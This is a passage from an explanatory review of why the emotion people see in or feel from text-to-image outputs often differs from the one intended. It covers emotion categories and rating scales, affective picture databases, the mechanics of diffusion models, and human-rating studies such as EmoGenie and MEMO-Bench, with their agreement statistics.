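# Mismatch between intended and perceived emotion in text-to-image generation

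## How emotion in pictures is defined and how a prompt becomes a picture

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. People use these models for illustrations, advertisements, book covers and much else, and they often want a picture to convey a certain feeling as well as show a certain subject. The emotion viewers see in the picture, or feel themselves, can differ from the one the prompt writer intended, even when the picture contains everything the prompt listed.

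In *EmoGenie*, Xing, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 prompts for scenes that should make a viewer angry, such as "a freshly painted wall with graffiti sprayed across it", and put each prompt through eight models. For each picture, fifteen people chose the main emotion it evoked in them. Anger won or tied the vote on 19 of the 50 pictures from the most successful model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image. Across the eight models, people often chose disgust instead. A picture can fail this test even if it shows exactly the wall and graffiti the prompt described.

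### Whose emotion

In text-to-image generation, "the emotion of the picture" can mean four things. The first is the emotion that the person writing the prompt intends. The second is the emotion the prompt states, though some prompts only describe a scene. The third is the emotion a person in the picture appears to have, which researchers call the expressed emotion. The fourth is the evoked emotion, which the viewer feels. "Perceived emotion" covers whatever emotion viewers report, whether they see it in the picture or feel it themselves.

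Suppose someone wants a picture of a bride overcome with joy and types "a bride crying during her wedding vows". The prompt mentions tears but names no emotion. Judged by her face alone, the bride in the picture may look sad, because wet eyes and a tight mouth also occur in grief. But a viewer who takes in the flowers and the smiling guests may feel touched and pleased. That viewer could honestly answer "sadness" when asked what the bride's face expresses and "contentment" when asked what the picture evokes. The picture would count as a failure in a study that measured only the expression, but closer to a success in one that measured only the viewer's feeling.

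A picture with nobody in it has no expressed emotion, so Xing and colleagues wrote separate sets of prompts for expressed and evoked emotion. The expressed-emotion prompts describe a person and name the feeling, as in "a teenage woman passenger with an annoyed expression, jaw slightly tightened". The evoked-emotion prompts describe scenes. Their stated rule is that every prompt makes its intended emotion explicit, but the printed examples for evoked emotion, including the graffiti prompt, contain no emotion word. The intended emotion can therefore differ from the one stated in the prompt before a model generates an image.

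It is less clear whether ordinary raters separate the picture from their own reaction. Kurdi, Lozano and Banaji (2016), in *Introducing the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS)*, tested a related distinction on 184 online participants. Some rated how positive or how intense each image was in itself, and others rated the feeling that the image produced in them. The ratings did not differ significantly, though a sample of this size could have missed a small difference. The researchers used only the first wording in their main study. The result does not settle the case of the bride, because neither group rated what a person in the picture feels.

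### Words and scales

Researchers record emotions either as categories from a fixed list of words or as positions on numerical scales. The psychologist Paul Ekman's list has six categories: happiness, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise. Xing and colleagues use these six plus "neutral" for expressed emotion. For evoked emotion, they use eight categories that the psychologist Joseph Mikels and colleagues introduced in 2005: amusement, awe, contentment, excitement, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. Mikels's list omits surprise and neutral, and half of its categories are pleasant, compared with only one clearly pleasant category in Ekman's.

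The choice of emotion list affects what counts as a mismatch. To compare labels from different systems, Mehta and Buntain (2024), in *Generating Fearful Images*, merged amusement, contentment and excitement into "joy" and converted awe into "surprise". Under this scheme, a quiet, contented scene generated from a prompt for excitement is not a mismatch, and a picture of a glacier that fills viewers with awe is labelled "surprise". Mehta and Buntain acknowledge the loss of detail among positive emotions as a limitation.

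Photographs are also spread very unevenly across the emotions on these lists. *EmoSet* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports 8 anger pictures and 74 disgust pictures among the 395 laboratory photographs in the set with Mikels's categories. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested machine raters on a Polish collection in which anger had the highest human rating of any emotion for 7 of 504 photographs. Still pictures, whether photographed or generated, seem rarely to make people feel anger more than any other emotion, so some of the shortfall in the 19 out of 50 above may be due to pictures in general and not to image generators. The comparison is loose because the people who assembled the photographs were not looking for anger in particular.

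Scales describe the same reactions without naming them. Three are standard:

- Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is.
- Arousal is how calm or activated the viewer feels.
- Dominance is how much in control, or how overpowered, the viewer feels.

Terror and rage are both unpleasant and high in arousal. Dominance helps separate them because a frightened person typically feels overpowered and an angry person typically does not.

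The usual instrument is the Self-Assessment Manikin, three rows of simple cartoon figures. The pleasure row runs from a smile to a frown, the arousal row from agitation to sleepiness, and the dominance row from a tiny figure to a very large one. In the common version, each row has five figures, and the viewer marks a figure or the gap between two, which gives a nine-point scale. In *Measuring emotion*, Bradley and Lang (1994) compared the manikin with an older questionnaire that requires 18 ratings instead of three. The two methods correlated highly for pleasure and arousal but diverged on dominance, where Bradley and Lang suggest that the manikin may follow the viewer's personal response more closely.

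An advantage of scales for studying mismatches is that they capture near misses. If a prompt for excitement yields a contented picture, the valence is about right but the arousal is too low. A category vote would count that picture as just as wrong as a frightening one. But averaging scale ratings can hide disagreement. A mean of 5 on the nine-point valence scale can come from viewers who feel little, or from a group in which half love the picture and half hate it.

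### Collections of rated pictures

Psychologists needed pictures with known effects long before image generators existed, so they built affective picture databases. These are sets of pictures published with normative ratings, which are the average ratings each picture received from a defined group of people under a standard procedure. The most widely used is the International Affective Picture System (IAPS). Marchewka, Żurawski and colleagues (2013) introduced another in *The Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS)*, partly because existing databases had too few pictures in some categories. Kurdi and colleagues built OASIS. Computer scientists have built a different kind of set, such as Emotion6 and EmoSet, to train software to recognise emotion.

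In the table below, the figures for IAPS and OASIS come from Kurdi and colleagues, those for NAPS from *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes*, and those for Emotion6 and EmoSet from Yang and colleagues.

| Collection | Pictures | Raters | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 1,195 | Introductory psychology students | Valence, arousal, dominance |
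| NAPS | 1,356 | 204 people, mostly European; about 55 ratings per picture | Valence, arousal, urge to approach or avoid |
| OASIS | 900 | 822 online workers in the United States; at least 100 ratings per picture on each scale | Valence or arousal |
| Emotion6 | 1,980 | 15 annotators per picture | Ekman's six categories |
| EmoSet | 118,102 | 10 annotators per picture | Yes or no to one of Mikels's eight categories |

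Normative ratings are specific to the group that gave them. For OASIS, Kurdi and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States, to keep cultural differences from affecting the ratings. Even within that group, the median standard deviation for a picture was 1.09 on the seven-point valence scale, so a typical rater was roughly a point away from the published average. Kurdi and colleagues built OASIS partly because the IAPS licence forbids placing its pictures on any website, which rules out online studies.

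Content and emotion are also correlated in these databases. *Characterization of the Nencki Affective Picture System by discrete emotional categories*, which added ratings of Ekman's six emotions to part of NAPS, cites earlier findings that highly arousing pictures in IAPS, both pleasant and unpleasant, mostly show people, while pictures of objects tend to be calm and neutral. It used 510 photographs chosen to spread faces, people, animals, objects and landscapes across the emotional range. Without such a spread, a difference between "arousing" and "calm" pictures may largely reflect whether they contain people.

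The computer-science sets are larger but less thoroughly checked. Nowicki and colleagues warn that such sets tend to have fewer raters and noisier labels, so software that does well on them may still predict normative ratings badly. Peng and colleagues, who made Emotion6 in 2015 from Flickr pictures, published how annotators' answers were spread across the emotions, whereas EmoSet gives each picture a single label. How EmoSet's labels were assigned matters because many later studies train their machine raters on them.

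Yang and colleagues started from Mikels's eight emotion words. They added synonyms from three reference works and other word forms ("amuse", "amused", "amusingly"), which made 810 search keywords. They searched four picture sites with these keywords and gathered 4.3 million pictures, or 3.3 million after removing duplicates and resolving conflicting tags. They provisionally labeled each picture with the emotion its keyword belonged to, so a photograph found with "grieve" was labeled as sadness.

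The team then hired 60 annotators who had scored above 30 on an empathy questionnaire and had matched the existing labels on at least 85% of 100 pictures from an older dataset. Ten annotators saw each picture with its provisional label and answered a question such as "Do you feel *excitement* when you see this picture?" The team kept the picture in the human-checked set if more than seven answered yes and deleted it otherwise.

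Yang and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because confirming an emotion is easier than picking one. But these questions test only for the emotion that the keyword supplied. An annotator who felt mild awe and strong fear at a picture of a storm could say yes to awe, and the fear would not be recorded. Pictures that people disagreed about were excluded, as were applicants whose reactions differed from earlier labels. Mehta and Buntain checked a sample of EmoSet labels by hand and accepted 96% of them, including some they had doubts about. This suggests the labels are plausible, but their check, like the original one, started with a label already in view. EmoSet therefore records which pictures a screened group will agree to call sad or exciting. It also has no "neutral" label, which matters for the automated audits that rely on it.

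### From the prompt to the picture

Most text-to-image models of recent years are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, the software takes a picture with its caption, adds a random amount of random noise $\epsilon$, and has a neural network guess what the added noise was. If $z_t$ is the picture at noise level $t$ and $c$ is the encoded caption, training reduces the average of

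$$\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \right\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess. In many systems $z$ is a compressed version of the picture and not the pixels themselves. No term in this expression refers to a viewer. The network gets better by predicting what pictures with a given caption tend to look like, and whatever it picks up about feelings comes by way of that.

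To generate a new picture, the system runs the process in reverse:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. One widely used encoder comes from CLIP, a network whose training places matching texts and pictures close together.
2. The system draws a field of pure random noise, which the user can fix or vary through a number called the seed.
3. The network estimates the noise in the field, given the encoded prompt, and the system removes part of it. It then repeats this on the result, often a few dozen times. The early rounds settle the layout and the large shapes, and the later ones supply texture and small detail.
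4. In each round the system can strengthen the effect of the prompt, a step known as guidance.
5. If the work took place on a compressed version, a decoder expands the result into the visible picture.

Guidance usually works by comparison. The network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and another with an empty prompt (written $\varnothing$), and the system exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right].$$

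When $w = 1$, the empty prompt cancels out. Larger values push the picture towards features that distinguish this prompt from no prompt, and make the results somewhat less varied. If captions with the word "lonely" mostly accompany grey skies and single figures seen from behind, strong guidance makes both more likely. It does not account for whether a given viewer finds them lonely or merely peaceful.

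Current products depart from this outline. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, two of the models that Xing and colleagues tested, use a variant called rectified flow, in which the network learns a direct path from noise to picture. Some services have a language model rewrite the prompt before generation. OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-Image-2, so explanations of its emotional errors that rely on noise and guidance are guesses.

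### What an emotion word leaves open

A prompt such as "amusement" leaves more undecided than "a dog" does, because the pictures that fit it need not share a subject. *EmoGen* (Yang, Feng and Huang, 2024) gives the example of toys, amusement parks and Christmas trees, which can all evoke amusement but which CLIP places far apart because it arranges pictures by what they show. When the researchers tried to teach a diffusion model the concept "amusement" from many such pictures using only the noise-prediction objective above, the model tended to produce colourful pictures with no clear subject. At the level of pixels, the examples had bright colour in common.

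The same paper measures how closely particular contents go with particular emotions. The researchers ran a trained emotion classifier on all EmoSet pictures with a given object or scene and averaged its output. Snowy mountains were associated with awe and cemeteries with sadness, while trees appeared under every emotion and were not associated with any one in particular. Because people had already sorted the pictures by emotion, the results probably exaggerate how clear the associations are. They still indicate why the model's choice of subject matters so much. The prompt "sadness" could produce a cemetery, a wilting plant, a weeping child or a rainy street, depending in large part on the random noise. It also does not specify whether the picture should show a sad person or make the viewer sad.

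Yang, Feng and Huang also report that earlier software, which changed a picture's style but kept its content, reached the target emotion 29% of the time. Atmosphere alone may therefore not convey the intended emotion if the picture has the wrong subject.

A mismatch can enter at several points between the author's intention and the viewer's answer, and the bride example shows most of them. First, the word "crying" does not distinguish joy from grief, and an author picturing a happy scene may not notice. Second, if "crying" mostly accompanied pictures of distress in the captions the model learned from, the model will tend to draw distress, even when the picture includes a wedding dress. Mehta and Buntain suspect a similar bias on a larger scale, with frightening pictures over-represented in training data, but their evidence comes from generated pictures, not from the training sets.

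The emotion shown can also vary with the random seed, so the same prompt may produce a smile under the tears in one picture and not in another. Even when the bride is smiling, the model may draw her eyes or the corners of her mouth slightly wrong, and small errors like these can change the expression. Some emotions also look alike. Fear and surprise share wide eyes and an open mouth, and people in the EmoGenie study often confused the two. Finally, the reading depends on the viewer. Some viewers read tears at a wedding as happy by convention, but others may not share that convention, or a personal experience such as a recent divorce may affect how they see the picture.

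One rating of one picture mixes all of these. Xing and colleagues generated a single picture for each prompt and model and discarded none. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it makes it impossible to tell whether a mismatch came from an unlucky seed or from a model that seldom gets the emotion right. Repeating the same prompt with many seeds would isolate the part due to sampling. Showing the same picture to different groups, and asking each group what the bride feels and what they feel themselves, would isolate the part due to viewers.

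## Experiments in which people rate first outputs

The most direct way to measure the mismatch is to give a model a prompt with a known target emotion, keep the first picture it returns, and ask people about it. A first output is closer to what an ordinary user gets than the pictures psychologists prepare for the laboratory, because psychologists can generate many and keep the best. The published experiments differ mainly in what they ask raters, and the scores depend heavily on the question.

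### Rating the fit to a displayed label

Lomas, van der Maden and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the alignment of AI with human emotions*, compared Stable Diffusion v1, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. They ran the first two in December 2022 and DALL-E 3 in October 2023. Newer systems have replaced all three, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the method is still worth studying.

Every prompt followed the same pattern, as in "a person expressing the emotion amusement". The researchers wrote one prompt about a person and one about a robot for each of five pleasant emotions (positive surprise, amusement, affection, satisfaction and gratitude) and five unpleasant ones (shock, hate, annoyance, dissatisfaction and resentment). Each model made four pictures per prompt, and the researchers kept all 240.

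Twenty-four adults in the United States and Britain then scored every picture in the set from 0 to 10 for how well it matched its caption, such as "expressing the emotion resentment". The captions didn't mention the person or robot, so that participants would judge the emotion rather than whether the model had drawn a robot.

People's ratings averaged 2.13 for Stable Diffusion v1, 5.79 for DALL-E 2 and 7.04 for DALL-E 3. Pictures of people scored higher than pictures of robots (5.51 versus 4.46). Ratings differed less between emotions than between models. Resentment scored lowest at 3.92, while positive surprise, amusement and shock all scored about 5.5. Lomas and colleagues suggest that high-arousal emotions may be easier to draw, but the pattern is weak at best, since satisfaction, a fairly calm feeling, scored slightly higher than annoyance.

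It is unclear how much of the 2.13 reflects emotion. A malformed face or an unrecognisable robot would also have lowered the score, and the study had no baseline of unemotional prompts for comparison, as the researchers point out. A smaller doubt concerns DALL-E 3's top ranking. The team used the model through ChatGPT, which can rewrite a prompt before the image model receives it, so some of the improvement may come from that rewriting.

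The displayed caption matters more than either of these. A rater who reads "resentment" under a picture looks for resentment in it, and may give a 7 to a face with a tight mouth and a sideways glance. The same picture might have earned an 8 for "annoyance", but the raters never saw it with that word. A high score therefore means that the picture is compatible with the intended emotion, but someone who saw only the picture might not think of that emotion. EmoSet's yes-or-no questions have the same weakness.

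Showing raters the label has advantages. Few people would think of "resentment" unprompted, and a forced choice between resentment, annoyance and dissatisfaction would penalise a model for missing distinctions that a face may be unable to express. A score from 0 to 10 also registers partial success. A low score is quite informative, because the raters knew the intended emotion and still could not see it. Showing every picture with all ten labels in turn would have combined the two approaches, but it would have required ten times as many ratings.

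### Asking viewers to name the emotion

In the EmoGenie study of October 2026, Xing and colleagues showed people the picture without the prompt and had them choose an emotion from a list. They wrote 800 prompts, 400 for expressed emotion and 400 for evoked emotion. The evoked-emotion set has 50 prompts for each of Mikels's eight categories. In the expressed-emotion set, the number of prompts per emotion ranges from 44 for neutral to 70 for surprise. Each expressed-emotion prompt gives the person's age group, gender and occupation or role, names the expression, and adds visible signs of it, such as "eyes glaring, fists clenched". Of these 400 prompts, 156 specify a mild expression, 110 a moderate one and 134 an intense one.

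Each of the eight models made one picture per prompt, 6,400 in all, and fifteen annotators judged every picture. They chose an emotion for each picture and rated how good it looked from 1 to 5. They also rated the strength of the expression in the expressed-emotion pictures and filled in the Self-Assessment Manikin for the evoked-emotion ones. The team later used these judgments to train EmoProbe, a machine rater. The paper does not give the annotators' ages or countries.

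A picture counts as a success if the intended emotion received the most votes or tied for the most. The table gives the percentage of successes for each model, along with the two emotions with the lowest success rates.

| Model | Expressed, all | Evoked, all | Expressed fear | Evoked anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ (2024) | 66.8 | 61.0 | 11.7 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | 48.0 | 59.0 | 0 | 8 |
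| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 65.5 | 62.0 | 23.3 | 2 |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | 73.2 | 72.5 | 43.3 | 12 |
| Z-Image (2025) | 79.2 | 70.8 | 41.7 | 16 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 82.2 | 77.2 | 46.7 | 38 |
| Seedream 5.0 (2026) | 76.5 | 72.8 | 20.0 | 32 |
| GPT-Image-2 (2026) | 90.8 | 75.2 | 86.7 | 22 |

GPT-Image-2 leads clearly on expressed emotion, with 363 successes out of 400 against 329 for Qwen-Image. On evoked emotion, Qwen-Image leads by only eight pictures. That gap comes entirely from the anger prompts, where Qwen-Image succeeded on 19 pictures and GPT-Image-2 on 11. On the other seven emotions combined, both models succeeded on 290 pictures out of 350. With one picture per prompt, a gap of this size could easily reverse on a second run, so it seems safer to call the two models level on evoked emotion than to treat Qwen-Image as the winner.

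Seven of the eight models did better on expressed than on evoked emotion. Some of this difference probably comes from the prompts, since a model can succeed on expressed emotion by following instructions about jaws and eyebrows.

The next table shows the lowest and highest success rate among the eight models for each emotion.

| Emotion | Expressed (%) | Evoked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 39.6–77.4 | 0–38 |
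| Disgust | 18.3–88.3 | 54–88 |
| Fear | 0–86.7 | 56–92 |
| Sadness | 30.3–100 | 54–94 |
| Happiness | 95.7–100 | – |
| Surprise | 80–100 | – |
| Neutral | 72.7–100 | – |
| Amusement | – | 42–74 |
| Awe | – | 62–80 |
| Contentment | – | 88–100 |
| Excitement | – | 74–84 |

The models differ most on expressed fear. Stable Diffusion 3 failed on all 60 fear prompts, while GPT-Image-2 succeeded on 52 and the runner-up, Qwen-Image, on 28. Viewers often mistook faces meant to look frightened for surprised ones. The reverse was less common, since every model succeeded on at least 80% of its surprise prompts. The weaker models may draw the features that the two expressions share and leave out those specific to fear. Viewers may also prefer the milder word when a face could be either.

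Viewers similarly confused anger with disgust. Even GPT-Image-2 succeeded on only 32 of the 53 expressed-anger prompts, and the other 21 made up more than half of its 37 failures on expressed emotion. PixArt-Σ, a much older model, succeeded on 41. With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models are better at every emotion. Unlike the other models, Stable Diffusion 3 often produced faces that viewers called neutral, which suggests that the expressions were too weak to read.

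Some errors on evoked emotion would bother a user more than others. Viewers often chose contentment for pictures meant to amuse. Those pictures were pleasant but not funny, and someone who wanted a cheerful illustration might well accept them. The weaker models also produced pictures for fear and sadness prompts that viewers associated with awe or contentment. These errors are much larger because they replace an unpleasant feeling with a pleasant one, but both kinds count the same in soft accuracy.

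Contentment looks like the easiest emotion to evoke, with success rates from 88% to 100%, but these rates may slightly overstate the models' ability. If viewers pick "contentment" for any pleasant scene that does not clearly suggest another emotion, the category will score well whatever the model does. The prompts also describe much of what creates the mood. One asks for "a warm blanket draped over a chair beside a glowing fireplace", so a model that draws those objects competently will probably convey contentment. The result shows that current models can render a scene that a person has already chosen for its mood, but not that they could produce a suitable scene from the word "contentment" alone.

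Photographs also rarely evoke anger more than any other emotion. One reason may be that anger depends on knowing who did something and that they meant to. The anger prompts describe violations, obstruction and unfair conduct, but a still picture of a scratched car, for example, cannot easily show who scratched it or that they did it deliberately. Showing the same annotators photographs of the same scenes would indicate how much of the failure is due to the generators.

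The older experiment left open whether people simply give ugly pictures lower ratings, and the ratings of visual quality help answer this. PixArt-Σ averaged 2.02 out of 5 for visual quality on expressed emotion, the lowest of the eight models, but viewers saw the intended emotion in 98.6% of its surprise pictures and 93.9% of its sadness pictures. People can evidently read an emotion in a badly made picture if the relevant features survive.

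### How much agreement a success requires

Xing and colleagues use a lenient measure called "soft accuracy", which counts a picture as a success if no other emotion gets more votes than the intended one. If a prompt asks for anger and six annotators choose anger, six choose disgust and three choose fear, the picture is a success, although nine of the fifteen people chose something else. The same votes would also count as a success for a disgust prompt. With eight categories and votes spread as evenly as possible, two votes out of fifteen would be enough.

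The average share of votes for the intended emotion, not GPT-Image-2's 90.8%, would therefore estimate the chance that a given viewer sees that emotion. In the example that share is 40%, so a rule requiring an outright majority, eight votes of fifteen, would count the picture as a failure. The paper does not report how many successes were ties or narrow wins, so the size of the difference is unknown, though the agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of it.

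To measure agreement on the emotion names, the team used a statistic called AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet devised. It compares how often two annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\mathrm{AC1} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of annotator pairs who chose the same category for the same picture, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The denominator in the preprint is $1 - P_o$, which must be a misprint, since perfect agreement would then require dividing by zero.

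Gwet's formula for chance agreement is

$$P_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \pi_k (1 - \pi_k),$$

where $q$ is the number of categories and $\pi_k$ is the share of all votes that went to category $k$. If annotators use the categories equally often, this reduces to $1/q$. Rearranging the first formula then recovers the plain agreement rate, $P_o = P_e + \mathrm{AC1}\,(1 - P_e)$.

For expressed emotion, the reported AC1 is 0.682. If annotators used the seven categories equally, $P_o = 0.143 + 0.682 \times 0.857$, or about 73%. For evoked emotion, AC1 is 0.449, and equal use of the eight categories gives $P_o = 0.125 + 0.449 \times 0.875$, or about 52%. Annotators surely did not use the categories exactly equally, and uneven use lowers $P_e$ and therefore $P_o$. But $P_o$ can never fall below AC1, so the true figures must lie between 68% and 73% for expressed emotion and between 45% and 52%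 for evoked emotion.

Two people who look at the same picture and name the feeling it gives them agree about half the time. For example, if ten annotators find a picture sad and five find it frightening, 55 of the 105 possible pairs of annotators agree, or 52%. Under soft accuracy, that picture would be a clear success for a sadness prompt, even though a third of its viewers would report a different feeling.

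The average includes both good and bad pictures, which limits what researchers can learn from it about viewers. A muddled picture will split the votes of people who would otherwise agree. Some of the disagreement must come from such pictures and some from real differences between people, such as whether they like storms. Collecting the same judgments on well-tested photographs would help to separate these two causes.

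Agreement on the numerical scales looks much better, at 0.784 for valence, 0.798 for arousal and 0.763 for dominance. These values come from a related statistic, AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses. Under the weights the team chose, two annotators who mark 5 and 7 on the nine-point scale receive 94% of the credit for full agreement. Emotion names receive no partial credit, so a split between sadness and fear counts the same as one between sadness and amusement. The higher values therefore do not prove that people agree more about how pleasant a picture is than about which emotion it evokes, though that may well be true.

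### Two other experiments on generated faces

For *MEMO-Bench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier asked people to name the emotion in generated portraits. They generated the portraits with twelve models from 2022 to 2024, using 100 prompts for each of six categories: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, worry and neutrality. Most prompts consisted mainly of emotion words. Twenty-nine volunteers viewed all 7,145 portraits in a laboratory, and the most common answer for each portrait became its label.

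The pictures were not strictly first outputs, because the researchers looked through them before the ratings and kept the ones that expressed an emotion. The number of pictures behind each score also varies, since only five of the twelve models have published percentages that fit exactly 100 pictures for every emotion. DALL-E 3 refused many anger prompts because of its content restrictions. Zhou and colleagues left such failures out of the success rate, though a user who asks for an angry face and receives nothing might count that as a failure.

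PixArt-Σ did best: the intended emotion won the vote for 74.5% of its portraits. Fooocus did worst, at 38.9%, even though the volunteers rated its pictures highest for visual quality. Fooocus's highest rate after happiness was 80%, for neutral faces, and its rate for worry was 7%. It may have tended to draw handsome, composed faces regardless of the prompt. Newer models were not reliably better in this experiment either. Stable Diffusion 3 scored 43.7%, while Stable Diffusion 1.5, from two years earlier, scored 48.4%.

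Happiness succeeded at least 90% of the time with every model, and worry never exceeded 42%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models generate positive emotions better than negative ones, but the list of options weakens this conclusion. Happiness was the only clearly pleasant option, so volunteers could choose it for any smiling face, whereas they often confused sadness and worry with each other and with neutrality. Happiness would probably have succeeded less often if the list had included other pleasant expressions. In the EmoGenie study, where the options included four pleasant emotions, amusement succeeded only 42% to 74% of the time. This comparison is only suggestive, because EmoGenie's viewers rated evoked emotion rather than expressed emotion.

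PixArt-Σ and Stable Diffusion 3 appear in both experiments, and PixArt-Σ scored much higher on faces in each. The scores for single emotions differed considerably between the experiments. PixArt-Σ succeeded on 60% of the sadness prompts in MEMO-Bench and 93.9% in EmoGenie, which, unlike MEMO-Bench, did not offer worry as an answer. On anger, it fell from 92% in MEMO-Bench to 77.4% in EmoGenie, which offered disgust as an answer while MEMO-Bench did not. Both differences are what one would expect if the available answers drive the result. However, Stable Diffusion 3 did slightly better on anger in EmoGenie (39.6%) than in MEMO-Bench (30%), and the EmoGenie prompts describe visible signs of the emotion as well as naming it, so a success rate for anger is hard to interpret without knowing both the available answers and the prompts.

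*EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) used a much longer list of 40 emotion categories, including bitterness, relief, longing, concentration and intoxication, and generated close-up faces against plain backgrounds. Thirteen people with training in psychology rated the faces. For the main set of 2,500 pictures, four of them scored each face from 0 to 7 on all 40 emotions. The study was designed to test software that recognises emotions, so it reports no success rate for the generators, but it does measure how closely trained observers agree about generated faces.

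The raters agreed poorly, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.19 across the 40 emotions (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Elation reached 0.58, amusement 0.56 and anger 0.46, while interest, concentration and contemplation were slightly below zero. Schuhmann and colleagues describe the average as "moderate", but their own charts mark 0.67 as acceptable agreement. They had also rejected faces with ambiguous expressions before the rating began, so agreement on first outputs would probably have been lower. The 0.19 is not directly comparable with EmoGenie's 0.682, because the formulas differ and scoring 40 emotions is harder than choosing one from seven.

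In a larger set of 19,999 faces, annotators judged whether a target emotion was present, and a face went on to the next annotator only after a yes. Of the original faces, 73% reached a second annotator and 55% reached a third. The third confirmed 82% of those, so roughly 45% of the original faces had three yes answers. A researcher could therefore report a success rate of 73%, 55% or roughly 45%, depending on whether one, two or three yes answers were required.

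Careless rating does not seem to explain much of this disagreement. When three annotators repeated some of their work, they gave the same answer 85% to 96% of the time, so much of the disagreement appears to come from differences between people. These figures somewhat overstate the annotators' consistency, because repeated yes-or-no answers match fairly often by chance.

### The objection that high scores reward stereotypes

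A model could also score well by drawing stereotyped faces that raters easily recognise. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett made the argument behind this worry in *Think AI Can Perceive Emotion?*, a Wall Street Journal essay from May 2024. The essay is mainly about software that reads emotions from faces. Barrett describes a job candidate who scowls while concentrating on a question, and an AI model that classifies the scowl as anger.

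*Emotion stereotypes in generative AI*, a companion page to the essay on the site How Emotions Are Made, applies the criticism to image generators. It shows what Midjourney and DALL-E each produced for the prompt "an angry person" on 14 February 2024, and describes the results as stereotypes that lack the richness of real emotional life. It adds that angry people in Western cultures scowl only about 35% of the time, and that about half the time when people scowl, they are not angry.

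One picture from each of two systems is weak evidence about generators in general. Even without that evidence, though, scoring pictures by the emotion viewers see in them can favor stereotypes over realism. Suppose one generator draws angry people realistically, so that 35% of them scowl and the rest cry, go still or smile stiffly, while another draws a scowl every time. If viewers call every scowl anger and call nothing else anger, the realistic generator scores 35% and the stereotyped one scores 100%.

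Several details of the experiments suggest that something like this is happening. The EmoGenie prompts specify conventional signs, such as glaring eyes and clenched fists, so a model that follows them closely will produce conventional faces. An example prompt from EmoNet-Face specifies a "strong facial expression" of triumph. The levels of agreement among trained raters are also consistent with this explanation. They agreed most on elation, amusement and anger, which have familiar facial expressions, and no more than chance on concentration, the state of Barrett's job candidate.

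These experiments can be defended as tests of communication. Someone who wants an angry face for a book cover needs readers to see anger, and readers will have no sound or movement, and perhaps no story, to help them. Illustrators and actors have long relied on signs of emotion that are clearer than those in ordinary life. According to a talk on emotion research transcribed by The Singju Post, people in large urban settings usually match posed faces to the expected emotion words, even though people don't make those faces very often. If the question is what viewers perceive, their answers are the right standard, and an image can legitimately succeed by using a recognisable convention.

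This reply seems right, but only for scores used to measure the emotion perceived by viewers who share the convention. It doesn't justify using the same pictures as evidence of what angry people look like, which is a real danger when researchers train emotion-recognition software on generated faces. Schuhmann and colleagues concede much of the point. They cite Barrett's theory that people construct emotions from context and learned concepts, and they recommend predicting a range of plausible emotions for each face instead of a single correct one.

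The objection also has more force if developers start to optimise for these scores. An author may want a woman who is furious and hiding it. Tuning a model to win the vote for anger would push it towards giving her a snarl, which would raise its soft accuracy. The same problem arises when a prompt asks for mild annoyance and a "jaw slightly tightened", because the success rate depends only on the emotion category. Xing and colleagues could check for this with their existing data, since their prompts specify three levels of intensity and their annotators rated the intensity they saw. Comparing the two for each model would show whether the high-scoring models succeed by exaggerating.

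## Generated pictures tested as laboratory stimuli

Showing people pictures is one of the most common ways psychologists induce emotions in studies. Some psychologists now generate these pictures with AI. They can rewrite the prompt, fix a badly drawn hand, or discard the picture and start again, so their studies measure what a person and a generator can produce together.

### What a laboratory needs from a picture

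Affective picture databases hold thousands of photographs, but few may suit a given experiment. Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond traditional stimuli*, needed pictures for a test of executive function, the mental skills people use to plan and to switch between tasks. Each picture had to show exactly two of four things: a person, an animal, a tree and a vehicle. Half the pictures had to be unpleasant and half neutral. Finding the twenty unpleasant photographs they needed of a person and a tree, with no animal or vehicle, would take a long search.

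Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images* that some IAPS pictures date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that outdated clothes could make a viewer nostalgic when the researcher wanted joy. If the joyful pictures come from one database and the sad ones from another, differences in sharpness may also get mixed up with differences in emotion. Generating pictures also lets researchers show scenes that would be wrong or impractical to photograph, such as a child in danger. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe generating pictures to enlarge IAPS in *Neural Responses to Natural Versus AI-generated Affective Images*.

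Chiu and colleagues say that negative pictures are scarce, while Behnke and colleagues say that databases hold more negative pictures than positive ones. Both can be true, because there are plenty of unpleasant photographs overall but not many of any one kind of scene.

Researchers have to validate a new picture before using it. They show it to people who resemble the future participants and do not know what it is meant to evoke, and collect enough ratings for a stable average. Ideally, the same people also rate established photographs, because a rating of 5 can mean different things in different groups.

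The intended emotion matters less to psychologists who validate their pictures than to ordinary users. If a picture meant to evoke anger turns out to evoke sadness, a psychologist can use it as a stimulus for sadness, but an illustrator who needed anger still needs a different one.

### Unpleasant and neutral scenes

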